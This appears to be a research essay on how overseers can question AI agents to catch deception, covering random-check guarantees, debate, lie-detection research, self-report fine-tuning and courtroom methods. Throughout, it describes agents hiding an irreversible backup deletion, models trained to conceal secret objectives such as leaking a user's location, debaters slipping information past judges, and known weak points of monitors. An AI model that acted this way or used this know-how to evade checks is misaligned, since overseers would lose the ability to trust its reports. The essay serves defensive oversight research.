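The rule also allows for the overseer's mistakes. Let c be the lowest chance that the overseer carries out a check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the check exposes the fault, which has probability at least 1 − q, and the overseer carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every incorrect check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The overseer divides the score by this number instead of q. If they get one check in ten wrong, the database job needs 3,328 passes.

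The agent can make c worse, for example by citing the right record but burying it in detail so that the overseer is more likely to misread it. Zhang and colleagues require c to hold even against an agent that does this, so an average success rate from tests with cooperative agents would not be enough.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof tracks the score of a false claim. If the score is 5 and the next check has a false-pass bound of 0.8, a pass raises the score to 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 and a fail drops it to zero. A false claim passes this check with probability at most 0.8, so the average score afterward is at most 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. The score of a false claim therefore cannot rise on average, whatever the agent has said so far. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

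Because the score starts at 1, its average over many reviews of false claims is still at most 1 when the overseer stops. If more than 5% of those reviews reached 20, they alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, since no score can be negative to offset them. So at most 5% of false claims can ever be accepted. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of reaching £20.

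This argument does not require the checks to be independent or the agent to be honest. The guarantee holds even if the agent adapts each answer to everything that came before and the overseer looks at the score after every check. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how common misconduct was beforehand, so the score should not be read as that probability.

The reviewer has to do a great deal of checking. Zhang and colleagues work through a schedule with 100 requirements, a 5% limit and a reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly. Even if every question is drawn at random, the reviewer needs 332 passed checks. If nobody made mistakes, checking each of the 100 requirements once would be enough.

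Every extra check also gives an honest agent another chance to fail. A true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving one check is the chance that the agent answers adequately times the chance that the overseer does the check correctly, and these results multiply across checks. If both chances are 99%, a true claim is guaranteed only a 67% chance of surviving 20 checks. An honest agent that has lost part of its log will do badly under this rule, so a rejection doesn't prove guilt.

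More powerful checks ease both problems. To check whether one matrix is the product of two others, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues set limits of 5% for accepting a wrong product and 10% for rejecting a correct one. Under their assumed error rates for the reviewer, five checks meet both limits. The reviewer would accept a wrong product too often with four checks and reject a correct one too often with six. Nobody has measured whether people can do these checks as reliably as the paper assumes, and its simulations use language models as the reviewers.

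### When the agent steers the questions

An overseer who follows up on odd answers may let the agent's replies lead them away from the old backups. Zhang and colleagues address this by mixing follow-ups with random checks. Before each round, the overseer fixes a probability λ that the next question will be a random draw. Otherwise, they can ask any question that can be checked. The agent sees only the question and cannot tell how the overseer chose it, so it cannot behave better on the random ones. Even if every follow-up is useless, a false claim fails each round with probability at least cλ/J, and the overseer can divide the score by 1 − cλ/J after each pass.

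This guarantee also requires many questions. If only 20% of the questions about the 100 requirements are random, the number of passes needed to accept the claim rises from 332 to 1,663. But the review can end much sooner if a follow-up question finds the fault.

The proof doesn't depend on who writes the follow-ups, so an opposing model could write them while the overseer draws the random questions. The overseer would benefit from anything the opponent found, and the calculated odds of detection would still hold if the opponent was incompetent or colluding with the agent. But the overseer couldn't treat the opponent's failure to find anything as strong evidence of innocence unless someone had shown how often the opponent misses faults that the agent is trying to hide.

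### How little a judge needs to read

With a good enough opponent, a judge has much less to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict, a number they call debate query complexity. They represent the disputed question as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.

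One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every gate, ending with the answer she is defending. The other, Bob, either accepts her working or points to a gate whose result does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. A gate's number takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, so the judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits in all.

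This works because the final answer must be right if the inputs are right and every gate's output follows from its inputs. So if Alice is defending a false answer, Bob has at least one bad gate to point to. If she is defending a true answer and has made no mistakes, any gate Bob picks will be correct, and the judge can dismiss a false accusation with as little effort as it takes to confirm a true one.

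Suppose each of the 1,000 steps in the database job has a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was allowed, and the job was proper only if every verdict is yes. Combining the verdicts takes 999 AND gates, so the judge reads 13 bits, ten for the gate's number and three for its values. Doubling the log would add only one bit to what the judge reads, but would double the number of random checks needed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has at most 2^ℓ possible places to look. If the right verdict depends on n bits of input and 2^ℓ is smaller than n, the judge would never look at some of those bits, and changing one of them could make the verdict wrong. The judge therefore needs to read at least log(n) bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge pick places at random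 lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

The main theorem extends this to every problem that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if the computation would take impractically long. The amount the judge must read still grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But the number of bits read is a poor measure of human effort. A judge can read "step 612" quickly but may need an hour to work out whether the deletion at that step was allowed.

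### What the opponent and the steps must be like

These results assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and wants to win. A real opposing model may miss the fault or have no reason to report it, and then the judge won't know where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as the theory predicts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also explains that in some arguments, both sides know that a flaw exists but neither can locate it.

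The judge must also be able to settle the dispute by looking at one small place. Suppose the agent copied a password into a file at step 300 and sent that file to an outside address at step 800, and each step looks harmless alone. An opposing model could still point to both steps using 20 bits. An overseer who read 300 random steps would have a 30% chance of finding a single bad step but only a 9% chance of seeing both of these, and would then have to notice the connection.

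Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which developers may not be able to arrange. They work out what a judge can verify by questioning one model alone. They consider a computation that repeatedly consults an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a database, and a judge who wants to avoid repeating every consultation. If the result would stay the same even with a fraction ε of the answers wrong, the judge needs to spot-check only about 1/ε answers. They suggest building in this tolerance by putting the same question to several people and taking the majority answer.

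Spot checks fail when the result depends on every answer being right. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method of questioning a single model can work efficiently for all such computations, because the judge would have to check every answer. Their paper also describes an exception for outside sources with a special algebraic structure. An opponent is most useful in cases like the database job, where one deletion among 1,000 steps makes the whole job improper.

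Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can partly control what the overseer learns by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They study a version of debate in which one side reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater can use that tolerance to slip extra information into its reports without hurting its chances of winning, and the amount can grow with every round. Their partial remedy is to have the cross-examiner look for small errors that persist over many rounds.

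### When the overseer can check only part of a claim

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a situation where the agent is the best one to choose the questions, though so far it has looked like the worst. A job applicant has had two previous jobs, and the new employer has time to interview only one of the former employers. The applicant's performance in each job has a score from 0 to 1, and every pair of scores is equally likely. The new employer wants to hire the applicant if the scores add up to at least 1. The applicant knows both scores and wants the job regardless.

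If the employer ignores what the applicant says, calls one former employer and hires on a score of at least 1/2, a quarter of hiring decisions will be wrong. Asking the applicant to state both scores and then checking one at random is no better. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose which former employer to call, and hires on a score of at least 2/3, only a sixth of decisions will be wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

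A high score is harder for an unsuitable applicant to produce, and an applicant who can't produce one doesn't get hired. In the database job, however, any agent can produce a clean step from a log of 1,000, whether or not it deleted a backup. Letting the agent choose what to show makes sense when the overseer can demand something that a well-behaved agent could usually supply and a badly behaved one usually couldn't, such as a working copy of every backup that existed before the job.

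Random checks work better in another of their examples. A suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses gave contradictory testimony, but the judge has time to investigate only one of them. The judge can't learn anything about whether the testimonies conflict from either one alone. Under the best rule, the lawyer must state both testimonies in full, and the judge then tosses a coin to decide which one to check. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer must have misstated at least one testimony, and the judge has an even chance of finding out. With ten equally likely versions of each testimony, this rule leads to a wrong decision 5% of the time, compared with 9% for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

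The two approaches can also work together. Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and deserves to be hired if at least two went well. The applicant names two jobs that supposedly went well, and the employer checks one of them at random. The employer then errs 3/16 of the time, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that doesn't use randomness. With an AI agent, the questioner would let the agent commit to a list of evidence in its favour, then check an item picked at random from that list.

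No choice of question eliminates the risk of a wrong decision. Suppose one agent handled both the backups and the migration properly, a second only the backups, and a third only the migration. The overseer wants to approve only the first but can check only one part. The second or third agent could also show any evidence that would persuade the overseer to approve the first. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision about each of these three agents add up to at least 1. They also show that with two parts the best rule errs at most a third of the time overall, and that it never needs more randomness than a coin toss.

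### When the overseer can check nothing

Sometimes no record exists, as when the overseer asks about an agent's aims. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) ask whether well-designed questions can still catch a liar. In their example, someone wants to find scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the questionnaire asks about each field directly, a liar can pass every time after noticing that accepted applicants who answer "no" for one field always answer "yes" for the other two.

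The questionnaire could instead ask about three books, each known only to scholars interested in both fields of a particular pair. Honest scholars who qualify will know either exactly one book or all three. A liar who can spot only patterns between two answers will find none and has to guess, which works half the time. A better set of seven questions reduces the liar's chances to a third, the lowest possible against such a liar. As the number of acceptable profiles grows, a suitable questionnaire can bring those chances close to zero.

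Adding questions can make a questionnaire less effective. In one example from the paper, a fourth question raises the liar's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5. A more serious weakness is that the method depends on the liar's limitations. A liar who can spot patterns linking two answers to a third can fully figure out the three-book questionnaire, and one who can handle sufficiently complicated patterns will defeat any questionnaire. The model also assumes that the liar cannot work out what the questions are for or imitate an acceptable set of answers.

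A language model that has read about the three books would probably understand why it was being asked about them. Indirect questions might catch a weak agent in an inconsistent story, but they will probably become less useful as agents become more capable. The guarantees for random checks, however, hold no matter how clever the agent is, provided the records are sound and the overseer can still read them correctly.

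## When the overseer chooses the questions

Random checks come with guarantees, but most overseers will ask about whatever looks important or suspicious, as a detective would. Detectives using their own methods are not very good at telling whether someone is lying. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 police officers with an average of nearly 22 years of experience questioned students about a mock drug deal that some of the students had taken part in. Each officer read a case file and could then ask anything. Only 17 of the 30 judged correctly whether their student was lying, barely better than guessing. They did no better when they watched a recording of a colleague's interrogation.

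The officers differed widely in how many questions they asked, what kind, and how often they interrupted. Other experiments have found more effective ways to question people. Some should also work on language models, while others exploit human weaknesses that models may not have.

### Open and closed wording

An open question, such as "What did you do with the files on the old server?", leaves the agent to decide what to mention. A closed question, such as "Did you delete a backup?", is harder to sidestep but reveals what the overseer is thinking about. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reviews four interview methods, all of which begin with a free account and then turn to specific questions or instructions. People who hear just the free account can tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance.

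Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman designed the cognitive interview to get more information from a cooperative witness's free account. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the sights, sounds and feelings of the event, to describe it as someone else there would have seen it, and to go through it in reverse order. These techniques mostly aid human memory. For an agent, searching its own log would work better.

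Two other techniques should transfer more easily. Interviewees say more after hearing an example of a detailed account than after being told to give "as many details as possible", probably because an example is easier to follow. An overseer could show the agent a sample report that accounts for every changed file. Interviewers can also ask for details that someone could check, such as named witnesses or receipts. Truthful people already give more of these than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations in one meta-analysis, and the gap grows to 0.80 when the interviewer asks for them. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, warn that most of these studies were small and that the method's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects. Still, it takes an overseer almost no effort to ask the agent for a step number and a record for each claim, and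 these would make the claims quicker to check.

Open questions work least well on an agent that leaves out one thing. In an experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, liars had to omit only one part of a mission, but they gave fewer details than truth-tellers even about the parts they had no need to hide, apparently to keep the story simple. The database agent likewise only has to omit step 612, but a model that writes long reports by default may not shorten the rest of its account.

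### Making the interview harder

Some parts of the cognitive interview turned out harder for liars than for truthful people, and researchers have built lie-detection methods around this. Interviewers may ask people to tell a story backwards, or to remember a car's number plate while they talk. If lying takes more effort than telling the truth, the extra burden should make liars easier to tell apart from truthful people.

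The evidence for this is disputed. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which these methods, together with unexpected questions and encouragement to say more, widened the difference between liars and truth-tellers by 0.42 standard deviations. In another meta-analysis, of 23 studies, observers were right 60% of the time with such methods and 48% without them. Guessing would give 50%, so part of the gap may be due to unusually poor results in the comparison groups. Critics had found the same problem in an earlier meta-analysis. Brennen and Magnussen report that when these critics reanalysed its data, the benefit was much smaller and the most favourable results came from the least reliable measurements.

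Even if the effect is real in people, it probably won't carry over to models. A model can easily remember a number plate, and one that reasons in writing can work out its story in reverse order before it replies. Harder questions could also lead honest agents to make more mistakes, which would leave the overseer worse off.

### Asking before revealing the evidence

The best-supported technique is to ask people about the evidence before telling them what it is. Hartwig developed it with Pär Anders Granhag and others, and called it Strategic Use of Evidence. In one experiment, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others touched the briefcase as part of an innocent task, so witness statements and fingerprints pointed to both groups. An interviewer disclosed this evidence at either the start or the end of the interview, and other students watched the recordings and judged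 who was lying.

Liars who learned of the evidence first fitted their stories around it. When the evidence came last, liars were less likely than truth-tellers to mention the shop or the briefcase, and more likely to contradict the evidence when answering direct questions. Observers judged whether someone was lying with about 61% accuracy after late disclosure and about 42% after early disclosure.

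Hartwig then tested whether people could learn the technique. Each of 82 police trainees questioned one suspect in a similar mock theft, half of them after about three hours of training. The training covered how to find the incriminating facts in a case file and plan questions around each one without revealing it. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, for example, the trainee would ask whether the suspect had a car, what it looked like, whether they had used it that day and where they had driven. The trained group judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group.

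Later work supports the main effect. A meta-analysis of eight studies found that liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did by 1.06 standard deviations, a very large gap for this field. Another meta-analysis, on the timing of disclosure, found an effect of 1.72. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, two forms of strategic disclosure each drew more contradictions from mock criminals than early disclosure did. However, most of the research comes from a few laboratories, and innocent people contradict the evidence too. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

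Vrij and colleagues report that interviewers got the best results by revealing evidence in steps, from vague to precise. An interviewer might first mention information that the suspect had recently visited the central station, and only later describe camera footage of the suspect collecting a package there at a particular time.

Suppose the overseer of the database job notices an entry they can't explain on the storage provider's list of deleted files. They could ask the agent which storage locations it used, then what it changed in each one, then what the backup store held before and after the job. They would say that a file seems to be missing only after those questions, and they would show the agent the entry last.

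This should work on models because it relies on the agent not knowing what evidence the overseer has, and does not require the agent to be nervous or tired. An agent that assumes the overseer can see every record has a good reason to mention the deletion, which is also what the overseer wants. If the agent instead says that it changed nothing in the backup store, the overseer, who already knew a file was gone, has a false statement on record and a reason to distrust the rest of the report.

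The evidence has to be genuine. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions by innocent people. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might be at least as likely as a person to confess to something it did not do.

### Questions the suspect did not expect

Liars often prepare for an interview, but they can't know exactly what the interviewer will ask. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed both members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. On the opening questions, which liars could have predicted, the lying pairs agreed with each other as well as the truthful pairs did. They agreed less than the truthful pairs when the interviewer asked about the layout of the restaurant or the order of events, or asked them to draw the room. The researchers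 could correctly classify up to 80% of people by how well pairs agreed on these unexpected questions, particularly in the drawings.

Several later studies found the same pattern, including with children and with questions about future plans, according to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*. One study was an exception, with truthful groups also more consistent on the expected questions. In an experiment described in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, people with a cover story spoke about their intentions in as much detail as truth-tellers, but gave less detail about how they had planned them.

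A difference between liars and truth-tellers helps only if the questioner uses it. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked children aged 10 to 12 unexpected questions. The children's willingness to answer helped distinguish the liars, but adults who watched these interviews were no better at spotting lies than adults who watched interviews with predictable questions.

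Unexpected questions alone are unlikely to trouble a language model, which can describe an imaginary restaurant in a few seconds. Comparing two accounts could still expose invented details, because whoever answers second does not know what the first one said. The overseer could get both accounts from the same model by questioning it in separate sessions.

### Asking several copies of the agent

An overseer can save the state of the conversation when the job ends, ask a question, then go back to the saved state and ask again. Each copy of the agent answers without knowing what the others said, so a lying agent has no earlier answer to repeat. Earlier studies of repeated interviews with people found liars no less consistent than truth-tellers, presumably because the liars repeated their first story (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016, *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*). Masip's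 team tried to prevent this by repeating the interview a week later without warning and asking for quick replies.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also expose an agent that only sometimes tells the truth. Suppose a guilty agent admits the deletion in 20% of attempts, independently each time. Asked once, it would probably deny it, but the chance of at least one admission from ten copies is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If an innocent agent wrongly admits a deletion in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one false admission from ten copies is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. That false-alarm rate is acceptable if the overseer uses an admission only to decide what to check.

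A stricter rule would prevent nearly all these false alarms but lose most of the benefit. In experiments on hidden objectives, Li and colleagues counted a detail as revealed only if it appeared in at least five of ten repetitions. The agent that admits the deletion 20% of the time would meet that standard in about 3% of cases.

Asking ten copies doesn't help if they all deny the deletion. Agreement between copies is weak evidence that an answer is true, because they are the same model and may invent the same thing. Li and colleagues built a training set of difficult exam questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Disagreement may only mean that the copies are guessing. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* reports that, in Masip's study, the correctness of people's answers separated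 liars from truth-tellers better than their consistency did. Overseers should likewise check answers against records where they can.

Copies also make it easier to use evidence. Once a police interviewer has told a suspect about the fingerprints, the suspect can't forget them. But an overseer can show one copy the provider's list, see how it explains the entry, and then question another copy that has never seen the list. The overseer can also compare different wordings and question orders this way.

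### Training the agent to admit mistakes

A developer can also change the agent so that simple questions work better. Li and colleagues call their method self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, making 770 examples. In one, the assistant answers correctly and, when the user asks, confirms that the answer was true. In the other, it answers incorrectly and then admits this. They trained GPT-4.1 on the assistant's side of both conversations, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

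They then gave the model four jobs, each with an objective it had to keep secret. In one, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. For each job, the researchers collected 20 runs with the secret objective and 20 without it. They asked the model a fixed set of eight multiple-choice questions ten times per run. The set had two questions on each of four topics. The table shows how well the answers identified the runs with a secret objective, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect).

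| Topic of the two questions | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Having a hidden objective | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| Complying with the rules | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 |
| Causing harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 |

When asked the best question, the trained model wrongly admitted to a secret objective in at most 1% of the trials where it had none. A GPT-4.1 monitor that read the transcripts found none of the secret objectives in three of the four jobs, although the researchers had deliberately chosen objectives that were hard to spot. In this experiment, asking the trained model worked far better than having another model read its work.

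The researchers used a fixed sequence of four questions to find out what the objective was. The model first chose between saying it had a secret objective and saying it did not. It then completed the sentence "My secret objective is", said whether there were other details, and gave them. This recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the job, compared with none before training. The results were unchanged in three of the four jobs when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to fall back on.

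Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than starting with an open one, which seems to conflict with the usual advice to begin with a free account. But the multiple-choice question revealed no evidence, and it sought an early commitment, which is also why an interviewer asks a suspect about a briefcase before mentioning fingerprints.

The commitment may have to come from the model itself. When the researchers inserted an admission into the conversation as if untrained GPT-4.1 had made it, the model still revealed nothing. But when they wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4's reply, including the words "My secret objective is", it went on to reveal every detail. When it had a cover story, it nearly always mentioned that story, and the share of true details recovered fell by 40 to 48% in three of the four jobs.

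The training worked well only when the model admitted its own mistakes. Training it to admit wrong answers that someone else had written into the conversation recovered no details of the secret objectives. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to call its answer false removed most of the benefit, even though the answer was false. Much of the benefit returned when the model was trained to report what it believed.

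These results are weaker evidence about an agent that deletes a backup on its own initiative, because the secret objectives came from written instructions that the model could still read when it answered. The trained model reported the objective in those instructions whether or not it had pursued it, and in some jobs it often had not. An aim that a model picked up during training might be much harder to describe. Confessing also meant disobeying the order to keep the objective confidential, and the training made the model less obedient in general. It followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that lower obedience explains most of the effect, but could not rule out that it contributed.

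A developer may not want to teach a working agent to make mistakes, so Li and colleagues also had ordinary GPT-4.1 do the jobs and the trained version answer questions about the transcripts. The F1 score on the best question fell only to 0.90, but the trained version no longer reliably resisted cover stories.

### Questions unrelated to the lie

Another approach is to ask questions unrelated to the suspected lie. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a language model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after it had given an answer, returning the conversation to that answer before each question. Some questions were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", some were factual, and others were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A simple statistical model then used the replies to estimate whether the original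 answer was a lie. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never admitted a lie.

The method worked well at the time. The researchers measured it by AUC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its AUC was nearly perfect on GPT-3.5 when the researchers had told the model to lie, and the method also worked on several other models. It reached only 0.76 in role-plays where the model lied to achieve a goal, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed.

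More recent tests are much less encouraging. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and deny it when asked. One version believed the user was a woman and used feminine endings when it translated her words into French, but said it had no information about her gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models held such beliefs. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The unrelated questions scored 0.85 on lies models had been told to tell, but only 0.50 on the trained models, which is no better than guessing. The questions also did poorly when the researchers told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so training alone does not explain the failure.

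Cooney and colleagues did better with a detector that examines a model's internal activity as it answers "did you lie in the last message?", but its score still fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested adding a scripted exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. This made little difference overall, though it helped a detector for Llama models on some tests and made one for Qwen models worse.

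A 2023 finding by Pacchiardi and colleagues offers one likely reason for these failures. Their detector's verdict closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could therefore miss a model that had lied once and was then going to tell the truth, such as an agent that hides one deletion and is honest about everything else.

### Fixed or adaptive questions

A fixed list of questions lets an overseer compare agents and learn how often innocent ones fail to answer each question. It also keeps the overseer from asking leading questions on a hunch. But an overseer who must stick to the list cannot follow up on a strange reply, and a model that has seen the list in training could learn what to say.

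Adapting the questions is useful only if the questioner knows what to adapt them to. The experienced officers in Hartwig's first study could follow up on anything and still did little better than chance. The trained recruits followed a set order, asking for a free account first and presenting the evidence last, but wrote their specific questions to fit the case. There is some support for the same idea with AI agents. In *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control*, Pramod, Khoriaty and colleagues (2026) found that letting a weaker monitor question an agent improved detection, and that most of the gain came from stating a specific concern.

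An overseer can combine fixed and tailored questions by asking one copy of the agent the fixed list, then using its replies to write questions for another copy. The overseer can still compare answers to the fixed list across jobs, and the second copy has no access to the reply that made the overseer suspicious.

### What the overseer does not suspect

The most effective police questioning in these studies began with evidence. Hartwig's trainees knew from a case file that a theft had taken place and what linked the suspect to it. In the database job, nothing looks wrong, so the overseer has no case file. Unless they happen to look at the provider's list, they have no reason to plan careful questions about the backup store.

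An overseer can ask a broader question while suspecting less in advance, but the agent can evade it more easily. "Did you do anything that cannot be undone?" covers the deletion even if the overseer never thought of backups. The agent could reply only that it closed some old network connections, and an overseer who knows nothing about step 612 would have little reason to press further.

Random checks can find problems nobody suspected, though they may take hundreds of attempts. In experiments, judges have failed to draw out important evidence even when they could ask a model anything. The difficulty grows with the gap in ability between the overseer and the agent. A more capable agent may do harm in ways the overseer doesn't know are possible, so the overseer may not think to ask the right question even after reading a complete and truthful list of the agent's actions.

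## What courts show about judges and opponents as questioners

An overseer who suspects nothing has little idea what to ask, while someone who stands to gain from exposing a fault at least has a reason to look for one. Courts have long used both kinds of questioner. In much of continental Europe, which uses inquisitorial systems, the judge leads the questioning. In adversarial systems, such as those of England and the United States, the parties question the witnesses and the judge mostly listens.

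The two systems overlap in practice. A German presiding judge reads the case file before the trial, asks each witness what they know, and then questions them, but the prosecution and defence can add questions. American judges may also question witnesses, and under Federal Rule of Evidence 611, they should keep reasonable control over how the lawyers question them.

### One witness, three rounds of questions

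Suppose a contractor's engineer moved a company's database by hand, and the company sues over the lost backup. The contractor's lawyer calls the engineer as a witness and begins with open questions, such as "What did you do on the night of the move?" At this stage Rule 611 generally forbids leading questions, which suggest their own answer. Crushendo's *FRE 611 Mode, Order of Evidence*, a study aid, gives the example "You saw the defendant run the red light, didn't you?" The rule keeps lawyers from giving a friendly witness the answers. But the engineer can describe the whole move without mentioning the backup, and the contractor's lawyer has no reason to ask about it.

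The company's lawyer then cross-examines the engineer and may ask leading questions, such as "You had access to the backup store that night?", "You deleted a file from it?" and "Your report doesn't mention that file?" Each question calls for a yes or no about one fact, so an answer about anything else stands out. A careful lawyer also has the record ready in case the engineer denies one of these facts. The witness in *Bronston* would have found it much harder to sidestep "You had a Swiss bank account yourself, didn't you?"

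In the third round, re-examination, the contractor's lawyer can ask why the engineer deleted the file. The engineer might answer that the store was full and the company's own manual said to remove the oldest backup. The company's lawyer had good reason not to ask. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reports that legal writers have called open questions "disastrous" in cross-examination because the witness may volunteer something that harms the lawyer's case.

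Leading questions leave less room for evasion, but the resulting account is largely in the questioner's words. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) notes that although a lawyer's questions are not evidence, statements inside them can influence how jurors see the witness. An overseer who reads "You hid the deletion, didn't you?" may likewise remember the accusation better than the reply. If an opposing model asks leading questions, the agent should get a chance to explain its answers afterwards.

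Under Rule 611, cross-examination should normally stay within the subjects of the first round of questioning and matters affecting the witness's credibility, unless the judge allows more. If the engineer had talked only about the new server, the company's lawyer might have had to argue for permission to ask about old backups. It would be a mistake to copy this limit for AI agents, because an agent that could confine its questioner to the topics in its own report would be very hard to catch.

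### Dividing the choice before trial

American civil cases also involve much questioning before trial, under rules that divide the choices differently. One party can send another written questions called interrogatories, normally no more than 25, which must be answered in writing and under oath within 30 days. The questioner chooses the topics and wording, but each follow-up counts toward the limit, and the other side's lawyers usually help draft the answers. This is close to giving an agent a fixed list of questions and plenty of time to reply.

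In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness in person, normally for up to seven hours in one day. Under Rule 30, as published by Justia, examination and cross-examination proceed largely as they would at trial. The lawyer can follow up immediately, and the witness must generally answer even if their own lawyer objects.

When a company or other organisation is questioned under Rule 30(b)(6), its opponent names the topics and the organisation picks who will speak about them. Without such a rule, a company could send one employee after another to say, perhaps truthfully, that somebody else knew the answer. According to *Proposed amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Rule 30*, the person chosen must testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization". The company doesn't have to send the employee who knows most, according to ALFA International, a network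 of law firms. Whoever it sends has to find out what the company knows.

Teams of AI agents create a similar problem, because the agent that writes the report may not know that another one deleted a backup. An overseer could name a topic, such as "every change to the backup store", and let the system choose which agent answers. The overseer could then hold that agent responsible for everything in the team's logs, so that it could not avoid a question by saying another agent did the work.

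A committee note reproduced by the U.S. Court of International Trade mentions problems with the legal rule, including overlong or ambiguous lists of topics and badly prepared witnesses. The two sides must now confer in good faith about the topics around the time the questioner serves notice. Discussing topics with an AI agent before questioning it would help an honest agent search the right records, but it would also warn a dishonest one. An overseer could reduce that risk by announcing a broad topic and withholding the evidence, as Hartwig's police trainees did.

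### Experiments with judges and opponents

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on the two systems in the 1970s. In one, which they ran with Allan Lind, participants heard evenly balanced evidence and decided whether a defendant had used force lawfully. Some had first seen other cases that led them to expect guilt. This expectation affected their judgement less when two opposing lawyers presented the facts than when one neutral lawyer did.

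In another of the team's experiments, law students played lawyers who had to pay for each fact they uncovered. When the early facts went heavily against a client, that client's lawyer investigated harder than a neutral one did. The judge then heard a more even mix of evidence than existed. An opposing model might similarly protect an overseer who expects the database job to be fine, but it might also make a good job look doubtful.

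Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects preferred adversarial procedures whatever legal system they were used to. Their preference is weak evidence about which procedure finds the truth. Thibaut and Walker's main experiments are also an imperfect guide to interrogation, because the lawyers in them presented facts and did not have to extract them from an evasive witness.

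In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared how well questioning by a judge and questioning by the parties revealed a hidden fact, and varied what the parties knew about it. Judge-led questioning revealed more when only one side had the information, but questioning by the parties did better when the other side also had some inkling of it.

This is probably the most useful result from the courtroom research for anyone choosing a questioner for an AI agent. In the database job, an opposing model that has searched the log and noticed step 612 is like the informed opponent. If it has only read the agent's report, it doesn't know about the deletion, and the overseer might be the better questioner. The experiment involved people in a simplified dispute, so even if the pattern carried over to AI agents, the size of the difference would not.

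### The economic case for opponents

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses an economic model to compare an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears from two opposing parties. Shin proves that hearing from the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. An arbitrator who hears from both parties can place the burden of proof where it reveals the most information.

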